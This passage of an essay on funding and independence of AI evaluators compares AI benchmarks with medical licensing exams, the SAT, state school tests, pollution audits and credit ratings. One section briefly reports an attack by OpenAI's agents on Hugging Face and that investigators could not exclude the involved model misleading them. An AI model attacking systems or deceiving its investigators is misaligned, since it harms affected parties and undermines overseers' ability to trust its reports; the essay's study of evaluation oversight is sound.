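Arena did not accept the study's main recommendation, and developers can still withhold the results of private tests. About five months after the study appeared, Arena began charging for private evaluations, and publishing every score would remove much of what its customers pay for.

### What to keep secret

The economic argument for secrecy is that people put effort into whatever they know will earn a reward. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an evaluator hides how much each part of a test counts. For example, if developers know that coding is worth 80% of a score and law 20%, they will work mostly on coding. If they know only that one of the two, chosen at random, will be worth 80%, a cautious developer will improve both. Hiding the weights works best when developers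 dislike risk and know better than the evaluator which skill is easier for them to improve.

Hidden weights also give the evaluator more room to favour a client. Suppose one developer's model solves 80% of coding items and 50% of mathematics items, while a rival's solves 60% and 70%. On a test with 50 items of each kind, both score 65%. With 60 coding items and 40 mathematics items, the first scores 68% and the second 64%, even though every answer key is correct. In Esposito and Zhang's model, companies try harder to influence a test in this way when more depends on the score and when the test's builder is easier to influence.

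Truong and colleagues worry most about secret tests from companies that also do business with the developers they rank, such as Scale AI, whose test items may resemble the training data it sells. As secret leaderboards multiply, they can also give conflicting rankings that outsiders can't explain.

They therefore want builders to keep a test's content private but publish its design. The College Board does this with the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests need stricter secrecy because a developer can record every question it receives, whereas a student forgets most of them. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing hidden questions regularly and limiting how often a model sees them. They acknowledge that some researchers would prefer to publish everything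 and keep adding questions, while others would give up public checking to prevent leaks.

Esposito and Zhang reach a similar conclusion by adding two kinds of openness to their formula for how a test's validity changes over time. Revealing the items increases exposure, so validity declines faster, but revealing the builder's procedures makes the builder more accountable, so it renews the test better. These procedures include how the builder chooses experts, checks for contamination and decides when to retire items, and who governs the test.

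These effects are assumptions of the model, and the distinction is less clear in practice. Outsiders can correct public test questions. FutureHouse found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions, while many of FrontierMath's errors went unnoticed for more than a year. Publishing procedures can also increase exposure, because developers learn what kind of task to practise.

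A test builder could publish items after retiring them. It would lose little by doing so if the best models already solved them, and outsiders could check whether its work was generally careful. But the check would come too late for anyone who had already relied on the scores, and old items may still reveal the format of current ones.

### Pollution auditors and credit ratings

The best evidence on how payment affects evaluators comes from an experiment with pollution audits. Certain factories in Gujarat, India, had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test another arrangement.

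The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one, 240 factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of a proper audit. Technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

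Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Factories under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most.

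The researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat checks would achieve alone. Chimneys are also easier to check than AI models, because two competent people should get similar readings from the same chimney, while a model's score can vary from run to run and depends on the software around it. The results apply most directly to safety audits, where a developer may want a favourable report, and less to tests developers buy privately to find their models' weaknesses.

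Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, show that an evaluator's reputation does not always prevent this problem. In 1970, Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's, but the difference disappeared once it too began charging companies.

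The consequences were much worse in the 2008 financial crisis. The official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of the housing market also contributed to those ratings, so the earlier comparison is better evidence of how payment affects ratings.

### Refusing developers' money

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the evaluators' independence. METR deals with part of the problem by refusing payment from AI companies. It says it has not accepted funding from them and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading developers, or donations made at their direction. It relies on other donors and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

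This policy is expensive. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says it has to compete with AI developers for researchers. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, more than most evaluators could raise from donors. If each researcher cost $700,000 a year, including computing and support (an invented figure), the $71 million would pay for about 50 researchers for two years.

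METR still accepts large amounts of free computing from developers. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided about $400,000 of it for METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages between about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. METR could have paid for the computing from its $71 million in donations, but it would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see the records.

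Access can influence an evaluator as much as money can. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information and access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could remove confidential details, and any company could withdraw without the public knowing, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. METR says its need for good relationships affected these terms and some of its judgements. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

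A company's right to withdraw silently creates the same risk of selective reporting as private testing at Arena. If a company withdraws after the evaluator finds something serious, the public sees results only from companies that did better. METR disclosed this option, but readers of such a report can't tell whether any company used it.

Personal ties between evaluators and AI companies are another concern. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing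 Anthropic. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to the work. Excluding them would make it harder to hire people who understand the systems.

Donors can have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, charitable funders and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the forum's standard for independence omits recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will end its access. Stricter rules on jobs and investments would be easy to write, but evaluators would lose some potential staff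 and donors.

### Pooled fees and random assignment

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would bring its founding members together and provide the initial funding. If five developers each contributed $2 million a year, the fund could pay for about 20 tests that each cost as much as APEX. An evaluator that displeased one developer would still have funding from the other four.

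But all five might prefer lenient tests. If the developers' association chose the evaluators, it could hire the ones that rarely found problems. A fund is more independent if its contributors can't choose the evaluators or stop paying after a bad result. But such a fund needs separate managers, who are paid out of the money for testing, and it probably needs legal power to collect the contributions.

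Random assignment prevents a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with the next contract. It requires several evaluators that can do the same work, which may be hard to find for specialised subjects such as biological weapons. Each evaluator must also learn the developer's systems and meet its security requirements. If that took five people four weeks at $10,000 per person per week, every new pairing would cost $200,000 before any testing began. Longer assignments would spread this cost over more tests but also give the evaluator and developer time to become close.

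In Gujarat, the regulator could require factories to accept an auditor they had not chosen, but a voluntary scheme for AI can't require this of developers. TNW reports that California's legislature has passed a bill to certify independent organisations that test AI. MLex (2026) describes another bill that would set independence standards for AI auditors. Certification gives a developer a list of approved evaluators, but the developer can still look for the most lenient one unless someone else chooses.

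### Published contracts and repeat checks

Publishing the contract between a developer and an evaluator takes almost no staff time. Readers could see who owns the test, who has the answers, and whether the developer can delay the report, remove findings or withdraw. If Epoch AI and OpenAI had published theirs in November 2024, the mathematicians and the public would have known about OpenAI's access before OpenAI announced o3's score.

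The main drawback of disclosure is that evaluators may lose business, because a developer may not want competitors to know which abilities it is testing or when it plans to release a model. The evaluator could wait until the release to publish and leave out technical details, but some developers might still go elsewhere. Epoch AI has kept OpenAI as a client while disclosing their projects, although it does not publish the full contracts. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and readers who learn that a developer paid for a test still don't know how much to distrust the score.

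Repeating part of a test can show whether the evaluator's work was sound. Running GPT-6 Astra on a fifth of the tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 would cost about $6,100 at list prices. Experts could also solve 40 of APEX's 200 tasks again, to check the answers as well as the marking. That would cost about $11,000 at Mercor's average advertised rate, or about 2% of what APEX cost to build.

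These checks deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an evaluator can gain $100,000 by giving a client a false report, and an inspector repeats the tests behind one report in five and detects any false report among them. The evaluator has a 20% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $500,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Losing its licence or most of its customers might cost the evaluator that much.

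An inspector of AI tests also needs access to the secret items and to the same version of the model, which the developer may have changed or withdrawn. Scores vary between runs even on the same version, so a different score on one task is weak evidence of dishonesty. The inspector therefore has to repeat many tasks or examine the original records of what the model did. Keeping those records is cheap, but the evaluator has to save them before anyone asks for a check.

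## Human tests paid for by candidates

For admissions and licensing exams, a university or licensing board requires a score, usually without paying for it, and each candidate pays a fee to take the test. The organisations that run these exams can have hundreds of thousands of customers, so no single one has much influence. An AI evaluator with four customers could lose a large share of its income by upsetting one of them.

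### The US medical licensing exam

Most doctors in the United States must pass the three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before they can apply for a full licence. Two non-profit organisations sponsor the exam. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) plays a central part in designing and developing it, and the members of the Federation of State Medical Boards issue the licences. The table combines fees from NBME's *Taking the United States Medical Licensing Examination* with numbers from USMLE's *Performance Data*.

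| Exam | Fee, 2026 and 2027 | Tests taken | Income at that fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | $695 | 55,530 (2025) | $38.6 million |
| Step 2 Clinical Knowledge | $695 | 45,694 (July 2024 to June 2025) | $31.8 million |
| Step 3 | $955 | 36,934 (2025) | $35.3 million |

The total is about 138,000 tests and $106 million in fees a year. This estimate is rough because it uses the fees for candidates from American medical schools, and some candidates abroad pay a surcharge. NBME also helps more than 1,600 students a year with the cost. Impala's *National Board of Medical Examiners*, a summary of NBME's tax filings, shows that it earned $173.5 million from all its programmes in 2024, including exams it sells to medical schools. It received no donations or government grants.

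The three exams cost $2,345, far less than a licence is worth to a doctor, so few candidates will give up medicine over the fee, and none can negotiate it. If one candidate drops out, the sponsors lose a few hundred dollars, whereas the builder of an AI test with five equal buyers loses a fifth of its income when one leaves. A new class of medical students needs the exams every year, and some candidates pay more than once, since about one in ten Step 1 tests in 2025 was a repeat attempt.

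The arrangement does little to keep prices down, because the boards choose the exam without paying for it, and candidates have to pay for the one they choose. Even so, NBME's surplus in 2024 was modest, at $11.2 million, or about 6% of its income.

Candidates would like an easy exam, as AI developers might, but a candidate for a medical licence can't switch to a more lenient examiner. Applicants to foreign universities sometimes can, because many universities accept several English tests. One is the Duolingo English Test, which costs $70. TOEFL Resources' *Duolingo Posts 2025 Financial Report* puts the test's 2025 revenue at $42 million and estimates that people took it about 600,000 times. This competition keeps fees low, but it also rewards tests that applicants find short or easy, unless universities check what each score means.

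### The College Board and ETS

The College Board, a non-profit membership organisation, runs the SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which let school students earn university credit. The College Board earned $1.007 billion from its programmes in 2024, according to Siviq's *College Entrance Examination Board*, which reproduces its tax filing. Nearly 1.2 million students in that year's graduating class had taken more than 4.3 million AP exams at American public schools.

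The College Board paid $276.9 million to Educational Testing Service (ETS), a non-profit that also runs its own tests, including the GRE for graduate schools and the TOEFL for learners of English. ETS earned about $909 million from its programmes in the year to September 2024. The College Board's payment equals about 30% of that, so even a large testing organisation can depend heavily on one customer.

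A state or school district often pays for the SAT when students take it on a school day. Impala's *College Board* reports that the share of SAT takers who tested on a school day rose from 49% in the class of 2020 to more than 67% three years later.

### The life of one item

USMLE's sponsors decide what the exam should cover before anyone writes a question. NBME's *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* (2026) describes a review that began in late 2025. Experts first examined the current content, and practising doctors then answered a survey about what they do, how often they do it and how much it matters for safe care. Such reviews typically take place every 5 to 10 years, and most AI benchmarks stay useful for far less time than that.

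USMLE expanded its coverage of nutrition in June 2026. A doctor writing a nutrition question for the exam might describe a patient who had weight-loss surgery five years ago and now has anaemia and numb feet, then ask which vitamin the patient lacks. The answer is B12. Folate is a good wrong option because a lack of it causes similar anaemia but not usually numb feet.

Other experts then check the question for medical errors and ambiguity. NBME counts 409 volunteers who work on USMLE. If each gave 40 hours a year and would otherwise charge $200 an hour (both invented figures), their time would be worth about $3.3 million a year. A company that writes AI tests usually has to pay for such work. Some USMLE committees now start from AI-drafted questions. Heather McNaw, a doctor who co-chairs one such committee, says this speeds up the first draft, but that questions requiring several layers of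 decisions are easier to write from scratch.

The testing organisation can next try out the new question in a live exam without counting it towards the score. Candidates don't know which questions are on trial, so they try equally hard on all of them, and they have already paid to take the exam. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of schoolchildren, has no fee-paying candidates. Its pilot tests account for a large part of the cost of developing a question, according to the National Academies' *Item Development*.

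Statisticians then calibrate the item, which means estimating its difficulty from the trial. In the simplest version of item response theory, a candidate's chance of answering correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the candidate's ability and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. Suppose 500 candidates of average ability (θ = 0) see the vitamin question and 350 answer it correctly. P is then 0.7 and b is about −0.85, with a standard error of about 0.10. With only 50 test-takers the standard error would be about 0.31. An AI test builder rarely has even 50 models of similar ability, and models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, so its estimates are less precise still.

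Once the organisation knows how difficult each question is, it can give candidates different sets of questions and still hold them to the same standard. A candidate whose questions are harder needs fewer correct answers to pass.

### Exposure limits and retirement

An adaptive test selects each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* (Seo, 2017) reports that the US licensing exam for nurses began using this method in 1994. Without a limit, an adaptive test would keep reusing the few questions that best measure ability, and candidates would soon pass them on to one another. Organisations therefore cap the share of candidates who see any one question.

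The cap determines how many items the organisation needs. If each candidate answers L questions and no item may appear in more than a share r of the tests, the pool must contain at least

L / r

items. A 50-question test with a cap of 20% needs at least 250 items, which would cost $500,000 at $2,000 each. With 50,000 candidates a year, that is $10 for each of the first year's candidates. Cutting the cap to 10% would double the pool and the cost, but the organisation could recover the difference by raising the fee by $10. Gu (2007), in *Designing Optimal Item Pools for Computerized Adaptive Tests with Exposure Controls*, looks for pools that meet such limits, use the items evenly and cost less to write.

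The organisation keeps monitoring the question after releasing it. If the share of average candidates who answer the vitamin question correctly rises from 70% to 85%, while their results on other questions stay the same, the question has probably leaked. The organisation would then retire it, as it would if medical advice changed. A retired question still has some value as practice material.

### What an item costs

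The most widely quoted estimate comes from Lawrence Rudner's 2010 work on the adaptive version of the GMAT, a business-school entrance test. *Automated Item Generation* reports that he put the cost of developing one question at $1,500 to $2,500. American prices have risen by about half since then, so the same work might now cost roughly $2,250 to $3,750.

For the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the National Academies put the cost of writing and reviewing at $1,000 to $2,500 for a question with fixed answer choices and $6,000 to $20,000 for a task built around a realistic scenario. Realism is expensive in human tests too, and APEX's realistic tasks look cheap by comparison at $2,500 each.

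Software can reduce these costs for some kinds of question. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reviews programs that produce number series, mental-rotation puzzles and similar items from rules. Difficulty predicted from the rules correlated with measured difficulty at 0.89 to 0.96, so an organisation may need fewer trials. Medical cases are harder to generate from rules, and NBME still has experts vet every AI draft.

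### The cost of each use

Human test items cost about as much to write as AI tasks, but far more people use the human items. The numbers in this table are illustrative. The last row uses the earlier example of a developer that runs a task 24 times on each of 200 checkpoints.

| Item | Cost to write | Uses | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in a human exam | $2,000 | 20,000 candidates | $0.10 |
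| Task in an AI benchmark | $2,500 | 50 models | $50 |
| Task in a developer's private test | $2,500 | 4,800 attempts | $0.52 |

The AI benchmark task costs 500 times as much per use as the exam question, almost entirely because it is used fewer times. Even if the two cost the same to write, the benchmark task would still cost 400 times as much per use.

Improving a question costs each candidate little because so many candidates share the expense. Step 1 has up to 280 questions, so at 10 cents each they account for about $28 of the $695 fee. If the sponsors spent another $1,000 reviewing each question, they would need only about $14 more from each candidate. Spending the same amount on each task in a 200-task AI benchmark would add $4,000 per model if the cost were split across 50 models. AI developers could afford this, but a benchmark builder would first have to persuade them to pay.

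The private test shows that cost per use can be a misleading guide to whether a test will pay for itself. Each use of a human exam brings in a separate fee, whereas a developer may run a task thousands of times as a single buyer, without necessarily paying more for each attempt.

### New candidates of similar ability

An organisation can also keep a question in a human test for years, because each year's candidates are new and about as able as the previous year's. In each of the five testing years from 2020–21 to 2024–25, students and graduates of MD programmes (one of two kinds of American medical degree) passed 98% of the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Knowledge tests they took. USMLE can adjust the passing score, so a constant pass rate doesn't prove that ability was constant. But these results show nothing like the rapid rise in AI scores on FrontierMath Tier 4.

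Under the calibration formula, such progress can make an item much less informative. When average ability is 0, 70% of test-takers solve the vitamin question. If average ability rises to 4, more than 99% solve it, and it provides about a twenty-seventh as much information about who is better. A medical exam can keep using the question because its candidates stay at about the same level. The exam also doesn't have to become harder every year, because it needs to measure ability most precisely around the pass mark.

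As Seo explains, item response theory assumes that the characteristics of the item and the test-taker stay constant. In human exams, careful secrecy keeps an item's difficulty nearly constant. Doctors who pass don't retake the exam, and most of the next candidates have never seen its questions. If an AI developer trains on a test item, its estimated difficulty becomes wrong for that developer's later models but may still be right for other companies' models, so the two groups' scores are no longer comparable.

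### When universities stopped requiring scores

Many American universities became "test-optional" in 2020, when the pandemic closed test centres, letting applicants decide whether to submit an SAT or ACT score. The University of California later stopped considering scores in admissions. Medical boards kept their test requirement, which makes NBME a useful comparison.

The table shows income from tests and other programmes. It draws on the 2024 filings already mentioned and ProPublica's *National Board Of Medical Examiners*, *College Board* and *Educational Testing Service*. ETS's financial year ends in September.

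| Organisation | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Change, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBME | $169 million | $130 million | $155 million | $174 million | +3% |
| College Board | $1,049 million | $762 million | $908 million | $1,007 million | −4% |
| ETS | $1,182 million | $945 million | $961 million | $909 million | −23% |

NBME lost almost a quarter of its programme income in 2020, but candidates who couldn't take the exam that year still needed a licence. The number of Step 1 tests rose from 38,734 in 2020 to 57,324 in 2024. NBME's income recovered even though USMLE permanently dropped a separate clinical-skills exam in 2021. American prices rose by more than a fifth between 2019 and 2024, so the recovery was smaller in real terms.

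The College Board's SAT revenue fell 30%, from $403 million in the last year before the pandemic to $281 million in 2023, according to TOEFL Resources' *College Board 990 Form Year Ending December 2023*. Its total programme income in 2023 was only about 9% below its 2019 level, so its other programmes must have grown.

Test-optional admissions can't explain all of the SAT's lost revenue. About 2.2 million students in the class of 2020 took the test, 1.5 million in the class of 2021 and 1.9 million in the class of 2023, so the number of students recovered more than revenue did. Students who don't have to submit a score have less reason to pay for a second attempt, but the growth of school-day testing may also have reduced the College Board's income per student.

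The number of students in each graduating class who took the ACT also fell, from about 1.67 million in 2020 to 1.30 million in 2021, and had recovered only slightly by 2024. That year Nexus Capital Management, a private equity firm, took over the previously non-profit organisation that runs the test.

ETS is the hardest case to interpret. Many graduate programmes stopped requiring its GRE, but its programme income was already falling before the pandemic, from $1,228 million in 2017 to $1,182 million in 2019. The TOEFL also faces cheaper competitors such as Duolingo's test, and the College Board paid ETS at least $23 million less in 2024 than in 2023. The tax filings don't show how much each of these contributed to the decline.

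Savings helped these organisations survive. Without gains from selling assets, ETS would have spent about $73 million more than it received in 2024. The College Board had net assets of about $2 billion, enough to cover two years of spending. A young AI evaluator would have no comparable savings if its main customers stopped requiring its scores.

Some universities have since restored the requirement to submit SAT or ACT scores. MIT did so in 2022 because scores helped it predict whether applicants could manage its courses, especially in mathematics. Dartmouth, Yale, Brown and Harvard announced similar changes in 2024, although Yale also accepts scores from other exams, including AP. These universities could compare applicants' scores with their later grades, and evidence that the scores were predictive helped bring back candidates who pay to take the tests. Most American universities remain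 test-optional.

### Who could require scores from AI systems

If somebody required AI models to take a test, the fee could be quite low. Suppose 20 developers each release five models a year, and every model must take a new test that costs $500,000 to build. Each model's share would be $5,000, and together these shares would pay for a completely new test every year. Adding $10,000 per model for computing and staff brings the fee to $15,000, about half the cost of running GPT-6 Astra once through Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 at list prices.

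Large customers could impose such a requirement. A group of hospitals, for instance, could agree to buy only AI systems with a score on a particular medical test. They could also check whether the test is valid by comparing scores with how well the systems later worked, as universities compare admissions test scores with students' later grades. But a hospital that turns away the best model because its developer refuses to have it tested may hurt itself more than the developer, whereas a medical board can easily turn away one doctor. Universities that competed for applicants had a similar reason to stop requiring the SAT. The hospitals would therefore need to act together and have several acceptable models to choose from.

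Cloud companies that sell access to many developers' models could require a test score before listing a model. This would be simple to enforce, but the companies would be setting a requirement for both their own products and their rivals', since Google and Microsoft build their own models, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

An insurer could refuse to cover a hospital's AI system if it has no recent test score, or charge more to cover it. This works only if the hospital needs the insurance and the insurer is willing to cover harm from AI. Governments could make a test compulsory by requiring it for systems they buy or by passing laws that require audits.

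A requirement could also apply to products built on AI models, such as medical assistants, because there are many more of these products than models. If developers paid $5,000 a year for each of 2,000 products, the income would be $10 million. This is the closest to how medical candidates pay, and losing one customer would barely reduce the income.

But many of those products would run on the same few models, so their developers would receive the test items again and again. Suppose each product gets 50 items chosen at random from a pool of 1,000, and 100 of the products use one developer's model. The chance that a particular item never reaches that developer is

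0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

The developer would therefore receive more than 99% of the pool. An exposure limit works for people because 100 candidates can't easily combine the items they saw. The test's builder would need a contract that bars the developer from keeping the items, and a way to check that the developer complied.

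## Human tests paid for by governments

American states' school tests are more like AI evaluations than licensing exams are, because the buyers are few and large. Federal law requires states that take certain federal school funds to test pupils in English and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school, and in science three times during their schooling. Each state chooses a test, usually hires a company to run it, and pays from its own budget, so pupils pay nothing. A company that loses a large state's contract can lose more than $60 million a year.

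### How California buys its tests

The California Department of Education's latest tender, *California Assessment System Request for Submissions CN260003* (2025), invited companies to run the state's tests from March 2027 to December 2032. About 2.95 million pupils a year are expected to take the main English and mathematics tests. Other tests cover science, Spanish and the progress of pupils still learning English.

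For most of these tests, the State Board of Education first approves a blueprint, which lists the parts of the curriculum to test and the number of questions on each. The contractor writes questions to fit the blueprint, and California teachers review them. Under state law, the board must consider each bidder's cost, security, experience in other states, and ability to produce valid scores and report them on time.

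The California Department of Education's *July 2021 Agenda Item #04* (2021) shows how the state compared bids in the previous round. Only two bidders qualified: ETS and Pearson, a large education company. Both had to demonstrate their systems before submitting a full plan and a price. A panel of state and school-district staff could award up to 5,000 points for quality and 1,250 for price. On each task, the lowest bidder received all the price points, and the other bidder received

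points available × lowest bid / own bid

A bid 50% above the lowest on a 42-point task would therefore earn 28 points.

| Bidder | Quality | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 4,763 | 888 | 5,651 |
| Pearson | 4,311 | 1,165 | 5,476 |

Pearson was cheaper on eight of the ten tasks, but ETS won. If price had counted for 30% of the points instead of 20%, Pearson would have won. Buyers of AI tests could also give quality more weight than price, but they would need a panel that can recognise a good test.

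Under the new contract, the state will withhold at least 10% of the budget for each task until the contractor has completed all the tasks, according to the California Department of Education's *California Assessment System Request for Submissions Question and Answer Document* (2026). On a contract as large as the current one, that would be more than $6 million a year. The contractor must also be ready to give its successor the questions, their statistics, and finished tests for one more year.

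These rules make it easier to change contractors, but California rarely does. Education Week (2002) reported that the state chose ETS that year. ETS won another contract in 2015, worth $240 million, although Pearson complained that reviewers had used a flawed scoring process and thrown away records of their rankings, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *California Approves Disputed Contract for State Testing With ETS*. ETS also had the highest score in the latest round. The California State Board of Education's *Final Minutes May 12-13, 2026* (2026) record a 9–0 vote to begin negotiations with it.

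### Why so few companies compete

Few companies can meet the technical requirements. California's testing system must serve 750,000 people at the same time and be able to expand to more than 2 million. A new company can't easily prove it can do this and has no record in other states to show.

Pearson had held Texas's whole testing contract, worth about $450 million over five years. When Texas divided the work into six parts, it attracted five qualified bidders. According to EdWeek Market Brief's *ETS Hauls in Texas Assessment Deals Worth $280M, Tops Pearson* (2015), most of the work then went to ETS. Dividing the contract helped Texas replace Pearson, though mostly with another very large organisation.

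AI developers probably have more bargaining power over test sellers than states do, because the market for AI tests has few buyers and many small sellers. A state that dislikes ETS's price may have only one other company to turn to.

### What states spend

*Strength in Numbers* (Chingos, 2012), a Brookings Institution study, gives the best-known estimate of what US states spend on school tests. Chingos added up the annual payments in states' contracts with testing companies. For the tests that federal law required, 44 states and the District of Columbia paid $669 million a year, or about $27 per pupil. Six companies received most of this money, and Pearson alone received 39%.

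The contracts left out some states, tests that federal law did not require, and work that states did themselves. Chingos estimated that all state testing cost roughly $1.7 billion a year. Ujifusa (2012), in *Standardized Testing Costs States $1.7 Billion a Year, Study Says*, reports that this was a quarter of 1% of spending on schools. Average spending was $65 per pupil in grades 3 to 9, ranging from $7 in New York to $114 in the District of Columbia. New York's figure is misleadingly low because its school districts pay for marking.

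American prices have risen by about 40% since 2012, so $27 then would be about $38 now. California's recent costs are lower than that, but it is the largest state and should pay less per pupil. The table divides figures from the California Department of Education's *2025 California Assessment of Student Performance and Progress Annual Implementation Update* (2026) by the 3.1 million pupils who take the English and mathematics tests.

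| Payment, 2025–26 | Amount | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Access to shared English and mathematics questions | $9.0 million | $2.90 |
| Reporting results to teachers | $0.5 million | $0.17 |
| ETS's contract to run all the tests and write the others | $66.3 million | $21.40 |
| Payments to school districts for giving the tests | $16.9 million | $5.45 |
| Total | $92.8 million | $29.92 |

The total includes tests in science and Spanish and special tests for pupils with severe disabilities, but not the tests for English learners. In 2013 a retired testing executive told California's legislature that the new English and mathematics tests alone would cost closer to $39 per pupil, Education Week (2013) reported. His estimate seems to have been too high.

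Despite these low costs, many states bought poor tests. *Standardized Testing and the Common Core Standards* (Chingos, 2013) reports that a third of states gave pupils in grades 4 and 8 only multiple-choice questions in reading and mathematics. It also cites research that found state tests covered only half of the standards they were supposed to measure. A good test cost perhaps $10 or $20 more per pupil than a cheap one, when schools spent about $10,500 on each pupil.

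Chingos blames politics. People who complain about bad tests often oppose testing altogether, while many supporters don't notice differences in quality or don't want to admit weaknesses. He suggested that Congress reserve $30 or $40 per pupil of existing school funding for tests alone, so that a state would gain nothing by buying cheaper tests. His findings suggest that large buyers with secure budgets won't necessarily pay for validity, which is a warning for AI testing.

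### How much states save by sharing

Most of the work of writing a test is the same for 100,000 pupils as for a million. Chingos estimated in 2012 that a state with 100,000 pupils would save 37%, or $1.4 million a year, by joining a group of states with a million pupils in total. That implies its cost per pupil would fall from about $38 to $24. A state with 500,000 pupils would save 25%, or $3.9 million, which implies a fall from about $31 per pupil to $23.

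These predictions come from comparing large and small states, which may differ in other ways. However, according to Education Next's *The Complicated Economics of Testing in the Era of Common Core Standards*, enrolment was the only characteristic in Chingos's data that predicted a state's costs.

States could share tests once most of them had adopted the Common Core, a set of standards for English and mathematics. In September 2010 the US Department of Education gave $330 million to two consortia of states to develop tests. The Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers (PARCC) had 26 members and Smarter Balanced had 31, with some states belonging to both. The grants covered development until September 2014, after which the members had to pay the running costs.

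Much of the federal money went to companies that already dominated the market. *Common-Core Testing Contracts Favor Big Vendors* (Cavanagh, 2014) reports that the consortia had awarded more than $300 million in contracts, with Pearson, McGraw-Hill and ETS among the main winners. Because states shared tests, fewer had to be written, but sharing did little to bring in new suppliers.

PARCC planned to charge a single fee for everything, including marking, and estimated the cost at $29.50 per pupil. Smarter Balanced developed the questions and some common services for $6.20 per pupil and left each state to arrange the rest, at an estimated $16.30 per pupil. Its consultants expected a state that did this alone to pay about $10 more per pupil than one that teamed up with others, and they advised other states to team up with California.

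Members of Smarter Balanced still share a secret pool of questions. The consortium tries out new ones by adding three to five to each pupil's test, along with a longer task. California's contractor should expect to handle 2,000 to 10,000 of these questions and tasks a year.

### Why members left

When a member leaves a consortium, the others must cover its share of the fixed costs. Chingos calculated that about 15% of PARCC's costs were fixed, or roughly $70 million. The other $25 per pupil, mostly for marking by hand, depended on how many pupils took the test. The price per pupil was therefore roughly

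$25 + $70 million / number of pupils

With 16 million pupils, the price would be about $29.40 per pupil. If half the pupils left, it would rise by about 15%, to $33.75. Chingos estimated that losing Florida, PARCC's second-largest member, would add 63 cents. He concluded that departures were unlikely to raise the price enough to make the consortium collapse.

His calculation was sound, but states also left for other reasons. Education First's *What Happened To State Tests* (2018) reports that five or six states left PARCC each year from 2013 to 2015, while three a year left Smarter Balanced. According to Bellwether (2019), the shared tests became a focus for complaints about federal interference and too much testing. Georgia said it left PARCC because of the cost, which is believable because it had been spending only about $14 per pupil. Florida's legislative leaders also complained about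 the cost, although the state's own tests appear to have cost more.

PARCC eventually stopped operating as a consortium, and the non-profit New Meridian took over licensing its questions. Smarter Balanced has survived with far fewer members. The District of Columbia joined 11 states and one territory as a member in October 2025, according to Smarter Balanced (2025). Members' freedom to choose their own contractors may have helped Smarter Balanced survive, but the two consortia also faced different political pressure.

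Smarter Balanced now charges $9 per pupil a year for access to its tests and teaching materials. Its operating officer explains in a letter that no state pays for more than 1 million pupils (Mitchell, 2022). Without this cap, California's fee would be about $28.4 million instead of $9 million. A state with 500,000 pupils pays $4.5 million, about three times as much per pupil as California. The cap gives the largest member less reason to leave, though it may seem unfair. If California left, the consortium would need two more states of 500,000 pupils to replace its fee.

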